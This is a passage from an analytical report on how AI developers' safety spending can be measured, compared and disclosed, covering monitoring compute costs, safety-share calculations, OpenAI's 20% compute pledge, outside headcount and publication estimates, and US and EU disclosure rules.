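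Almost all of the cost of this monitoring is computing, and it depends on how many actions the monitor checks, not how many it blocks. At a tenth of a cent per check, a billion checks a month would cost $1m, even if the monitor never blocked anything. A headcount would include only the people who handle the 50 cases and those who build the system.

OpenAI has estimated the cost of its own monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new checks add about 20% to computing needs, and that OpenAI is absorbing the bill instead of charging customers for it. (This is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power to alignment research.)

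The dollar cost depends on which computing the 20% applies to. If the invented developer adopted similar checks for agents whose computing costs $1bn a year, the checks would cost $200m a year, or $100m for the half-year. The developer's fully loaded total would then rise from $265m to $365m.

The marginal cost of the same checks could be from about zero to $140m. With enough spare machines, the developer would pay only for electricity. If it had to rent all the extra capacity at the market price, it would pay $140m. If it couldn't get more machines at all, the checks would displace paying customers, and the cost would be lost sales.

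If a developer records what each monitor is checking, it can avoid counting a monitor twice or leaving it out. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would record an owner for every monitoring job and a pointer to the work it monitors. An accountant could then separate the monitoring of customers' agents from the monitoring of research agents, and check that the price of an agent's computing time didn't already include its monitor.

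Monitoring should have its own entry within core safety, separate from research, because its cost grows with use. If customers ran twice as many agents, the invented developer's monitoring bill would rise from $200m to $400m a year, even if it checked each action no more closely. Publishing the monitoring cost per dollar of computing monitored, which is 20 cents in both cases, would let readers distinguish growth in use from stricter checks.

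## Turning totals into shares and comparing companies

In the year of its decision, the invented developer spent $619m on safety, fully loaded, with $204m going to safety staff and $415m to their computing power. The computing power consisted of $210m for the 3% of research compute that safety work already had, $175m for the redirected machines and $30m for the rentals. Whether $619m is a lot depends on the size of the company, so most readers will want a *safety share*, which is safety spending, safety staff or safety computing power divided by a stated total.

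The safety figure (the numerator) and the total (the denominator) have to be calculated by the same method. Suppose all the developer's technical staff get 60% of their pay in stock. If the developer includes stock in its safety spending but divides by a research budget that leaves stock out, it will mistakenly report a share of 7.0%. It could defensibly report 6.2%, which includes stock in both figures, or 5.9%, which includes it in neither.

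Both figures also have to cover the same period. Safety was 3.5% of the developer's research spending from January to June, 8.8% from July to December, and 6.2% for the whole year. If the developer took its safety spending for the second half, doubled that figure, and divided it by the year's total research spending, it would get 8.8% again. That is a fair forecast of next year's share, but this year's actual share was 6.2%.

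### Five shares for the same year

| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New spending caused by the decision | $42m ÷ $10.042bn | 0.4% |
| All safety spending, fully loaded | $619m ÷ $10.042bn | 6.2% |
| Research compute | $415m ÷ $7.03bn | 5.9% |
| Technical staff, average over the year | 170 ÷ 2,010 | 8.5% |
| Technical staff at year end | 220 ÷ 2,020 | 10.9% |

The $10.042bn is the original research and development expense plus the $42m the decision added. The 20 replacement hires raise the year-end staff total by 20 but the average for the year by only 10, because they arrived in July.

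The 0.4% is the part of the year's research bill that exists because of the decision, which a shareholder might want to know. But it leaves out nearly all the safety work, so as an estimate of the developer's safety share it would be too low by a factor of almost 15.

The 6.2% share is the best of the five for comparing developers' effort, because it covers both staff and computing. It is a weighted average. Staff make up 24% of the developer's research spending, and 8.5% of that goes to safety. Computing makes up 70%, and 5.9% of that goes to safety. The remaining 6% is the "other" expense, none of which the developer assigns to safety. If the developer divided that expense by headcount, the overall share would be 6.7%.

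The compute share captures little of the work that depends mostly on people, while the staff shares capture little of the work that depends mostly on computing power and give a junior tester the same weight as the head of a research team. In this example the staff shares are higher because safety work uses less computing power per person than the developer's other research. The compute share would be higher at a company whose safety work consisted mainly of large experiments.

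The average staff share measures effort over the year, and the year-end share measures how much of the staff is working on safety as the next year begins. A company that moves people to safety late in the year can report a more flattering number by using the year-end share. Anthropic's latest transfer came on 30 November, when Mathur reported that more than 100 people were moving. If Anthropic still had the roughly 5,300 employees that thezvi counted at the end of September, 100 people would be 1.9% of its year-end staff, but their work in December would be less than 0.2% of the year's staff time.

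None of the five denominators includes the cost of serving customers. If the developer spent another $5bn a year on computing for customers, and none of that went to safety, safety's share of all its computing would be 3.4% instead of 5.9%.

A share can also fall while safety spending grows. If the developer doubled its research spending next year and raised its safety spending by half, to $929m, the share would drop from 6.2% to 4.6%. Critics could then correctly say that safety had become a lower priority, even though the company had never spent more on it. A developer should therefore publish the dollar amounts next to the percentage.

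### OpenAI's 20%

The best-known public target for a safety share comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

The numerator in that promise covers only the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. OpenAI said the new team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, bias and disinformation, so computing power for a misuse filter on ChatGPT wouldn't count. The denominator is the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", which includes only what it had or had arranged to get by July 2023.

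Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that nobody told the team doing the work how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

These readings differ greatly for a fast-growing company. Suppose a company has secured 100,000 accelerators when it makes the promise, and that number doubles each year, reaching 800,000 in the fourth year. If an accelerator-year is one accelerator running for a year, the company has 1.5 million accelerator-years over the four years.

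| What "20%" means | Accelerator-years for safety | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original machines each year | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the original machines each year | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| 20% of all machines each year | 300,000 | 20% |

The wording of the 2023 promise fits either of the first two rows. Someone who remembered only "20% of compute for safety" would expect the amount of computing in the third row, which is 15 times the amount in the first.

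On 1 August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety work throughout the company, in a post that Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduces. He introduced this with "as we said last july", but the promise differed from the 2023 one. The numerator now covered all safety efforts, including work that OpenAI had listed separately in 2023, instead of only superintelligence alignment. The denominator was no longer tied to July 2023, and the promise no longer included the four-year period.

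Altman's version could be harder or easier to meet than the original. In the example above, 20% of all machines is nearly four times as much computing as 20% of the original ones. But if the company already used 15% of its machines for filters, monitoring and testing, it would need to add only five percentage points, none of which would have to go to superintelligence. Windows Central changed the promise again by summarising it as "up to 20%", which a company could satisfy with 1%.

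Kahn reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, that the team never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and these sources said its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

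This is good evidence that the team was short of computing power, since several people agreed and one of the team's leaders said so under his own name. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had already broken the promise as written. The 2023 announcement dedicated the 20% to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team's budget wasn't necessarily all that counted toward it. And if most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, the company still had until July 2027. That second reading is convenient for OpenAI, though, because it would make the promise almost impossible to check before the deadline, which is why a target of this kind needs a minimum for each year.

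OpenAI's more recent figures don't settle the matter. OpenAI reported a 77% rise in documented safety and alignment workweeks for January to September 2026, but a growth rate doesn't show what share of research work went to safety. If total research work stayed the same, the share could have risen from 2% to 3.5%, or from 10% to 17.7%. The figure also measures people's time, while the promise was about computing power.

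OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot with the type of work. This estimate is easy to confuse with this promise. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* says that AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to alignment problems, but the article itself limits the figure to the inference that OpenAI monitors. If a company monitored a quarter of its computing, a 20% increase on that quarter would add 5% to the total, and monitoring would make up 4.8% of the new total.

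### A third of the research budget

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors asked for much more in 2024. According to Gan's summary, they call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The denominator is money, so it includes salaries as well as machines. Including "ethical use" makes the numerator broader than most developers' definition of safety, and could bring in work on bias and privacy.

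A third of the invented developer's $10.042bn budget is $3.35bn, and it spends $619m on safety. Reassigning staff alone would not close the gap. Even if all its technical staff worked on safety, their $2.41bn cost plus the $415m of computing power would be only 28% of the budget. If a third of its staff worked on safety, the developer would also have to devote about 36% of its research compute to safety to reach a third of the budget, assuming that none of the "other" expense counted.

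The cheaper way to reach a third is to count more of the existing work as safety. If training that makes a model both safer and more useful took up 39% of research compute, counting all of it could close the whole gap. This is *relabelling*, which means reporting unchanged work under a new category.

Counting only the extra cost of the safety requirements prevents most of this. In the earlier example of a $60m training project, the extra cost was a sixth of the total. Even if all the developer's remaining research compute went to projects like that one, the developer's safety share would be 17%, about half of the third that Bengio and his co-authors want. A company that claims to have reached a third should therefore publish its rule for dual-purpose work with the result.

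Companies can also choose how much to include in the denominator, because "research and development" has no obvious boundary. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5bn on research compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released made up only 9.6% of this. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. A company with the same costs and $100m of safety computing would have a share of 2%, but it could report 21% if it counted only the final training runs as its research budget.

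Actual spending is a better test than a budget, because a budget is a plan that can change. A developer could set aside a third for safety in January, move the machines back to a delayed product in May, and still say truthfully that it had budgeted a third.

### Counting safety staff from outside

Because the companies publish so little, outsiders have tried to estimate safety shares. The estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called too low came from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Olson asked it to investigate for her March 2026 column after the companies declined to provide staff numbers. According to Mint's version of the column, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at those three companies and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Together the four had more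 than 11,000 employees, so those 373 made up at most 3.4% of staff.

The numerator, 373, could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bug hunters are often outsiders, so some of them may not be among the 11,000. But the analysis could easily miss an engineer who cleans training data if their profile doesn't mention safety, and Olson acknowledges that it probably left out some relevant staff.

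The companies' objection that safety is embedded in many teams is reasonable, but only a very large undercount would mean that the true share is large. If Glass.ai found only half the safety staff, the true share would be about 7%. A 20% share would require at least 2,200 safety staff, which would mean Glass.ai missed five out of every six.

The column gives a separate number, 119, only for Anthropic. That would be 5.2% of the roughly 2,300 employees it had at the end of 2025. But Anthropic was hiring so fast that it may have had about 3,000 by March, which would make the share 4%. An outside count of safety staff has to be divided by total headcount from the same month, or growth alone will distort the share.

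The denominator also includes lawyers, salespeople and everyone else on the payroll. If the invented developer had 2,000 employees besides its technical staff, its year-end share would fall from 10.9% to 5.5%, even though the same 220 people would be doing the same work.

Olson writes that the real measure of a company's commitment is what it spends its money on. Headcount is a poor substitute because it leaves out computing power, which is about two-thirds of the invented developer's safety spending, and counts a fellow on a short contract the same as a researcher with millions in stock. Headcount is also a poor guide to results. Olson mentions that roughly a dozen people, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the DeepMind work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize.

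### Counting publications

Another approach is to look at what companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He gave the titles to a Google language model, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

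The safety share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, which surprised Finke. He called Anthropic's decline "very robust", but he added in his cross-post that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, which weakens any ranking of the companies.

The method can misclassify a publication because its title may not reveal what the work was about. It also rounds each title's probability of being about safety, so ten titles at 40% each would count as zero safety publications when the best guess is four. A commenter on the cross-post pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program hadn't searched. Finke accepted this and planned a second version.

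Another objection, from a different commenter, is much harder to fix. Leading companies keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret, so publications can't show what fraction of their research is about safety. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its main AI models, which further complicates its numbers.

Secrecy can badly distort the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company devotes 10% of its research projects to safety. It publishes half of its safety projects but only one in 20 of the others. For every 100 projects, it publishes five on safety and 4.5 on other subjects, so safety makes up 53% of its publications. If it then publishes one in ten of the others, safety's share drops to 36%, although the research hasn't changed. Similarly, Finke suggests that Anthropic's decline may be due to its product teams publishing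 more.

Publication counts don't measure spending either. One blog post might describe a week of one person's work and another an experiment that cost $20m in computing, but Finke counts them equally. He suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would bring the count a little closer to staff time but would still leave out computing costs. He describes his result as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know, which seems about right.

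### Comparing companies

Two developers can both publish honest safety shares that aren't comparable. In the made-up disclosure by Dean and Larsen, 64% of a company's computing power goes to capability research and 4% to other research. Filters against misuse use another 4%, customers 21%, and 7% is idle. If all the other research is about safety, the company could report any of these:

| Numerator | Denominator | Safety share |
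|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All computing | 4.0% |
| Safety research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and misuse filters | All computing | 8.0% |
| Safety research and misuse filters | All computing except idle machines | 8.6% |

One company's 4.0% and another's 8.6% could describe identical companies, so a reader who compared the figures might wrongly conclude that the second cared twice as much about safety. Similarly, the 6% that Soni reports for Anthropic is a share of research compute in a single week, so we can't tell from it whether the company is ahead of or behind OpenAI's 20% promise.

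Outsiders can sometimes estimate a denominator themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power that five leading developers use for research and for serving customers. The estimates are based on use rather than ownership because some of the developers mostly rent from other companies. But multiplying Epoch AI's total for Anthropic by 6% would overstate its safety computing, since the 6% doesn't apply to the machines that serve customers.

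Safety's share of spending can also differ from its share of calculations. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If safety work had 6% of a company's chip hours but did half as many calculations per chip hour as other work, it would do about 3% of the calculations. Spending is the better basis for a safety share, because the company pays for the chips even when they are idle.

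A headcount comparison also understates the safety work of companies that buy it from outside. If a developer pays a testing firm $50m to look for dangerous capabilities, the payment counts towards its fully loaded safety spending but doesn't change the share of its staff who work on safety. A developer that hired the same testers directly would look more committed.

Even well-matched shares can mislead when companies differ greatly in size. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141m on research compute in the year to September 2025, according to Denain and Wu. If it spent a fifth of that on safety testing, the total would be $28m, less than 0.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Yet $28m would buy the same amount of testing at either company if they paid the same prices. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon costs a small developer almost as much as a large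 one, so a small developer with a powerful model may need to spend a higher share just to do the basic tests.

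## What disclosure rules require today

The main US accounting and securities rules don't require an AI developer to publish its safety spending. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) and the EU's code of practice don't require a public total either. The invented developer could therefore publish $42m, $265m, $619m or nothing. If it publishes a figure, though, quite a few rules affect how it must define and describe that figure.

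### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

Reuters had already reviewed a draft. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relies on that review, says that the draft devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to risk factors but did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research. In the newspaper's paraphrase, the draft said that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on safety investment are unclear. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, in Swedish, adds that the draft called safety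 work resource-intensive. In effect, the draft told investors that safety has an opportunity cost but did not say how large it is.

The Indian Express (2026) and the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) report figures for revenue, computing and losses from the public version of the filing, but none for safety. These articles don't establish that the 318-page filing omits a safety figure. Confirming that would require searching the filing and its later amendments.

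The filing does estimate some of the revenue that stricter safeguards might cost. According to The Indian Express, the estimate is that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24bn for those months, so these customers brought in about $1.7bn to $2.3bn. Not all of that is a cost of safety, because a breach of commercial terms may have nothing to do with safety, and Anthropic would have saved the expense of serving anyone it blocked. The press accounts give no cost for the pre-training delay disclosed in the same filing.

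thezvi thinks the prospectus downplays the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. That is plausible, since shareholders would bear those costs. A company has less room to adjust its story to the audience if it gives investors and lawmakers the same figure, calculated the same way.

Even the total for Anthropic's computing is easy to get wrong. The Indian Express reports $8.95bn of computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, while Kahn (2026), in *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1*, gives $5.6bn for the same period. The higher figure fits better with a Wall Street Journal report, quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic spent more on computing in that half-year than the $7.3bn it spent in all of 2025. The lower figure may cover a narrower category. If an outsider learned that safety had used $300m of computing, they would calculate its share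 as 3.4% using the higher total and 5.4% using the lower.

### What the accounts have to show

ASC 730, the Financial Accounting Standards Board's research standard, requires US companies that follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) to disclose the total research and development cost they charged to expense in each period. The invented developer would report $10.042bn. It wouldn't have to divide that total by purpose, so a transfer of engineers from pre-training to safety wouldn't show.

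A newer standard, ASU 2024-03, will require listed companies to break down their expense lines, but only by type of cost. For each relevant line in the income statement, companies must disclose in a note the amounts of employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and inventory purchases, and describe the remainder in words. Oil and gas companies have a further category. The standard applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports in years that begin after 15 December 2027. A company with a calendar financial year will therefore publish its first such note in early 2028, covering 2027.

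The note won't mention safety, but it could supply a better denominator by showing that the invented developer's research expense included roughly $2bn of pay. An outsider who knew that safety took 8.5% of staff time could then correctly estimate safety pay at about $170m. In practice, the estimate would be somewhat high because the compensation figure would also include the managers and support staff whom the developer counts as overhead.

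The segment reporting rule is the one most likely to force a company to disclose a safety figure. A segment is a part of a business whose results the chief decision-maker, usually the chief executive, reviews separately. Some companies have only one segment. Under ASU 2023-07, a listed company must disclose each significant expense category for which this person regularly receives figures and which is included in the segment's reported profit.

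Suppose the invented developer's chief executive gets a monthly report with a line of about $50m for safety. Over a year, that is 6% of research expense. The standard sets no percentage for "significant", so the developer and its auditor would have to judge whether the line qualified. If they decided it did, the developer would have to publish it using the internal report's method, which could be fully loaded cost or pay alone. The figure could not include income lost by delaying a model, because that isn't an expense.

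Giving the chief executive percentages instead of dollars might not avoid the rule. It also covers amounts that are easy to compute from what the executive receives, so a monthly report with the research computing bill and safety's share of it would probably trigger disclosure. The sure way to avoid disclosure is never to give the chief executive regular cost figures for safety, but a company that calls safety a priority would be expected to provide them.

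A similar rule covers staff numbers. The SEC's Regulation S-K, which sets the contents of company filings, requires a listed company to state how many people it employs. The company must also describe any workforce measures or objectives that management focuses on, if they are material (important to a reasonable investor). A developer whose management focused on a target for safety staff might therefore have to disclose that target.

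### Management's discussion

Every prospectus and annual report also contains management's discussion and analysis, in which executives explain the results. Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires them to describe known trends and uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on revenue or income. They must also explain material changes in the figures from one period to the next.

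The invented developer could probably leave its $42m of extra spending out of this discussion, because it is 0.4% of research expense and would change few investors' minds about the shares. If the same decision delayed a model and lost $360m of income, the delay would be much more likely to need a mention. So the rule can require a company to discuss the consequence of a safety decision without requiring it to disclose the cost of the safety work.

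Companies sometimes know that an effect is coming but can't measure it. Kahn quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's margins "may compress" as new computing capacity comes online, because the expense arrives before the revenue. A company could similarly warn, without giving a marginal or fully loaded cost, that moving staff to safety work may delay models and that it can't yet estimate the lost revenue.

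### Rules for a voluntary figure

In 2020 the SEC issued guidance on performance metrics in management's discussion, such as active users, staff turnover or energy consumption. A safety share would fit easily among these metrics. The SEC generally expects a company to define each metric, explain the calculation, and say why the metric is useful to investors and how management uses it. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing the change, the reasons and the effect.

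If the invented developer reported its average staff share (8.5%) one year and its year-end share (10.9%) the next, it would have to consider telling readers that most of the apparent rise came from the change in measure. Before Anthropic's 6% could go into an annual report, its definition would have to state the one-week sample and the rule for dual-purpose work. The requirement to say how management uses the metric may be the most revealing, because a company that calculates its safety share once a year for publication and doesn't otherwise look at it would have little to write.

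The SEC has stricter rules for *non-GAAP measures*, which add amounts to the standard accounting figures or remove amounts from them. Kahn gives an example from the prospectus, where Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 19% for its most recent quarter, leaving out stock awards, non-cash charitable contributions and the cost of settling authors' copyright claims. The Tech Portal's figures imply a margin of about 8% for the second quarter with those costs included, a difference of around $1.2bn.

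A listed company that publishes a non-GAAP measure anywhere, including in a press release, must also give the closest GAAP figure and a reconciliation, which is a table that gets from one to the other. In SEC filings, it must give the GAAP figure at least equal prominence. Headcounts are not financial measures, so these rules don't cover them. The treatment of the invented developer's figures would probably be as follows:

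| Figure | Probable treatment | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| 220 people on safety at year end | Operating metric | A definition of safety staff and the date of the count |
| $619m, all safety spending, fully loaded | Breakdown of reported expense | A definition, the allocation method and a link to the $10.042bn |
| $517m, the same without stock awards | Non-GAAP measure | A reconciliation that adds back $102m of stock |
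| $689m, with the redirected computing at market prices | Non-GAAP measure that the SEC may consider misleading | A good reason to publish it at all |
| $42m, marginal cost | Estimate of the effect of a decision | The baseline and the main assumptions |
| $360m, income lost to a delay | Estimate of something that never happened | The sales forecast, kept apart from reported results |

The $517m figure is based on staff receiving 60% of their pay in stock, as in an earlier example. The $689m figure is a problem because the developer would be replacing the cost in its accounts with a price it never paid. SEC staff have warned that a measure can mislead if a company invents its own accounting method to calculate it.

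SEC staff have also warned against leaving out normal, recurring cash operating expenses. Testing and monitoring models is part of an AI developer's ordinary business, so the SEC would have good grounds to object to a developer showing investors its "profit before safety costs", even if the developer reconciled the figure perfectly.

During a share offering, a company also has to be careful about publishing new figures outside the prospectus, because regulators may treat them as part of the sales pitch. Anthropic cited this "quiet period" when it declined to answer the L.A. Times' questions in October. A company asked for a safety figure in those months will probably refer the person to the filing.

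### True statements that mislead

Suppose the invented developer announces in December, "Since June we have added 100 engineers to our safety teams, an investment of $60m." Both figures are accurate, but most readers would conclude that the developer had hired 100 people and spent $60m more on staff, when its staff spending rose by only $12m. The announcement would be even more misleading if the engineers were due back in their old teams in January.

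US securities law treats such half-truths much more severely than silence. Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes what the company did say misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors can't use this part of the rule to sue over pure silence. The developer could therefore have said nothing about the transfer, unless another rule required disclosure, but once it described the transfer, it had to include enough to keep the description from misleading readers.

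The rule covers press releases and essays as well as filings, and it also protects people who buy shares in private companies. But an investor who sues must show that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, that the fact was material, and that the deception caused a loss. That would be hard here, because the $60m is only 0.6% of the research budget and the share price might not move when the truth came out.

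A suit would have a better chance if the developer had told shareholders only that its safety decision cost $42m when it already expected the delay to reduce its income by $360m, because it would have left out the fact that mattered most to them.

Statements in a prospectus carry more risk. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a company has almost no defence if its prospectus contains a materially false or misleading statement, and people who bought shares issued under that prospectus can sue without proving intent. Calling a figure an opinion doesn't remove the risk. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached that opinion. "We believe that about a tenth of our staff work on safety" would be risky in a prospectus if the only basis was one manager's guess.

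Listed companies have some legal protection for predictions and plans if they label them as such and add meaningful warnings. The protection doesn't cover private companies or statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A listed company's promise to use 20% of next year's computing power for safety could qualify, but a claim that it used 20% last year could not.

Courts also tend to dismiss legal claims over broad aspirations. The L.A. Times counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for developing AI for humanity's benefit, and quoted the company's warning that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve" it. An investor would struggle to show that such language was false. A dollar figure is much easier to disprove, so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer the aspiration.

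In 2023 the SEC charged a US subsidiary of DWS, a German asset manager, with overstating how far it built environmental and social factors into its investment process. The subsidiary paid $19m to settle that case without admitting or denying the findings. Its claim was similar to an AI developer's claim that safety is part of everyone's job. The SEC relied on rules for investment advisers, so the case isn't a precedent for AI developers, but it shows that a regulator can check this kind of claim against what staff did.

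Consumer law applies to both public and private companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and it doesn't have to prove intent. Someone who picked a chatbot because its maker said it had "added 100 engineers" to safety might qualify as misled, but the FTC would have to show that such claims influence customers, which may be difficult for a staffing figure.

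The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the main danger for a developer is often the order that follows, which can restrict what it says for 20 years. According to the L.A. Times, the FTC accused Google in 2011 of deceiving users about privacy, and a year later Google paid a then-record $22.5m over its treatment of people using Apple's Safari browser. The first case ended in an order, and the penalty was for breaking it. Google admitted no wrongdoing. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its filing that the FTC had sent it a formal demand in October for information about consumer protection and the safety and security of its products.

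### AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is strictest on *large frontier developers*. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500m of revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its unreleased models, uses outside evaluators and ensures staff follow the framework. It must review the framework every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

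Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. These disclosures need not cover the money, staff numbers or computing power devoted to safety, and the law doesn't require an independent audit. A developer can satisfy the provision on outside evaluators by describing its approach to using them.

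But SB 53 does require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the invented developer committed in its framework to use at least 8% of its research compute for safety, and then used 4%, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1m per violation. OpenAI's 20% pledge would have been far easier to enforce in such a framework than in a blog post, although the attorney general would still have had to determine what total the 20% referred to. Because these commitments are enforceable, developers have a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

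SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition could cover the claim about 100 added engineers if their work was to prevent catastrophes. The state may be able to penalize a private developer more directly under SB 53 than under securities law, since it wouldn't have to find an investor who lost money.

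New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days in most cases. Penalties can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Like SB 53, the act requires developers to disclose how they manage risks but not how much they spend on doing so.

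A developer covered by Illinois' SB 315 that is preparing a safety figure should also check whether the law's final text requires it to report resources or undergo an audit. If an audit is required, the developer should find out whether the auditor examines resources or only compliance with the developer's framework, and whether the findings become public.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with resources much more directly. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, those that could pose *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harm across the EU market.

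Measure 8.2 of that chapter commits each signatory's management to oversee how resources are allocated to the people responsible for these risks. The resources must be appropriate to the risks, and they include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Under an appendix, the teams testing models also need adequate staffing, engineering support and computing budgets.

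The code sets no minimum share and doesn't say how much is appropriate. Marginal cost would be the wrong figure for a signatory to report, because the measure concerns the resources available to the people responsible. Engineers redirected to safety work count in full for as long as they stay on it. Staff numbers and accelerator hours would probably be better evidence than dollars, and a fully loaded figure would help show whether the total was in proportion to the company's size.

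Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may never see any of this information. The European Commission can demand further documents under the AI Act, so it could ask a developer for a breakdown of its safety resources. A developer with no records would then have to reconstruct them.

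### Listed and private companies

Most US rules requiring published accounts apply only to listed companies, but the AI laws and the rules against deception mostly apply to unlisted companies too.

| Rule | Listed developer | Private developer |
|---|---|---|
| Total research expense (ASC 730) | Must publish it in audited accounts | Must disclose it in GAAP accounts, but seldom has to publish those |
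| Expense types (ASU 2024-03) and segment expenses | Applies | Generally doesn't apply |
| Known trends, workforce measures, SEC rules on metrics and non-GAAP figures | Applies | Doesn't apply until it files for a listing |
| Rule 10b-5 | Applies | Applies when people buy or sell its shares |
| Section 11 | Applies to registered share offerings | Doesn't apply to private fundraising |
| FTC rules on deception | Applies | Applies |
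| SB 53, RAISE Act | Applies if it meets the thresholds | Applies if it meets the thresholds |
| EU code | Applies if it signs | Applies if it signs |

Listing therefore changed Anthropic's disclosure of its general finances more than its disclosure of safety spending. The Tech Portal reports that the amended prospectus disclosed about $895bn in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8bn due within 12 months. No rule requires the company to disclose how much of that capacity will be used for safety work.

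A developer inside a much larger listed company may have to disclose less than Anthropic. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and SpaceX owns the business that develops Grok. The parent company judges whether an amount is material by comparing it with its own results, so a safety budget that would be material for Anthropic could be too small to be material for Alphabet.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. It must therefore also give its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted that purpose. The statement must include the objectives and standards the board has set, and factual information on how well the company has met them. Privately held benefit corporations have this duty too, but Delaware law doesn't generally require them to publish the statement.

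The board chooses the standards, so it could adopt a safety share as one of them. It would then have to report the result to shareholders even in a bad year, which none of the accounting rules would require.

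## Writing a safety spending statement

No rule specifies which safety figure to publish, so developers should choose one based on what they want to show. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them and advocating regulation. Testing that claim about the level of effort requires a fully loaded cost, including the public information and lobbying that a count of technical safety work leaves out. In November, he wrote that the company had given up revenue for its mission. That claim is about opportunity cost, so payroll data can't confirm or refute it.

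| Question | Measure | The invented developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it devote to safety? | Fully loaded cost | $619m for the year |
| How much safety work did the decision add? | Fully loaded cost of that work | $265m |
| How much did the decision add to its spending? | Marginal cost | $42m |
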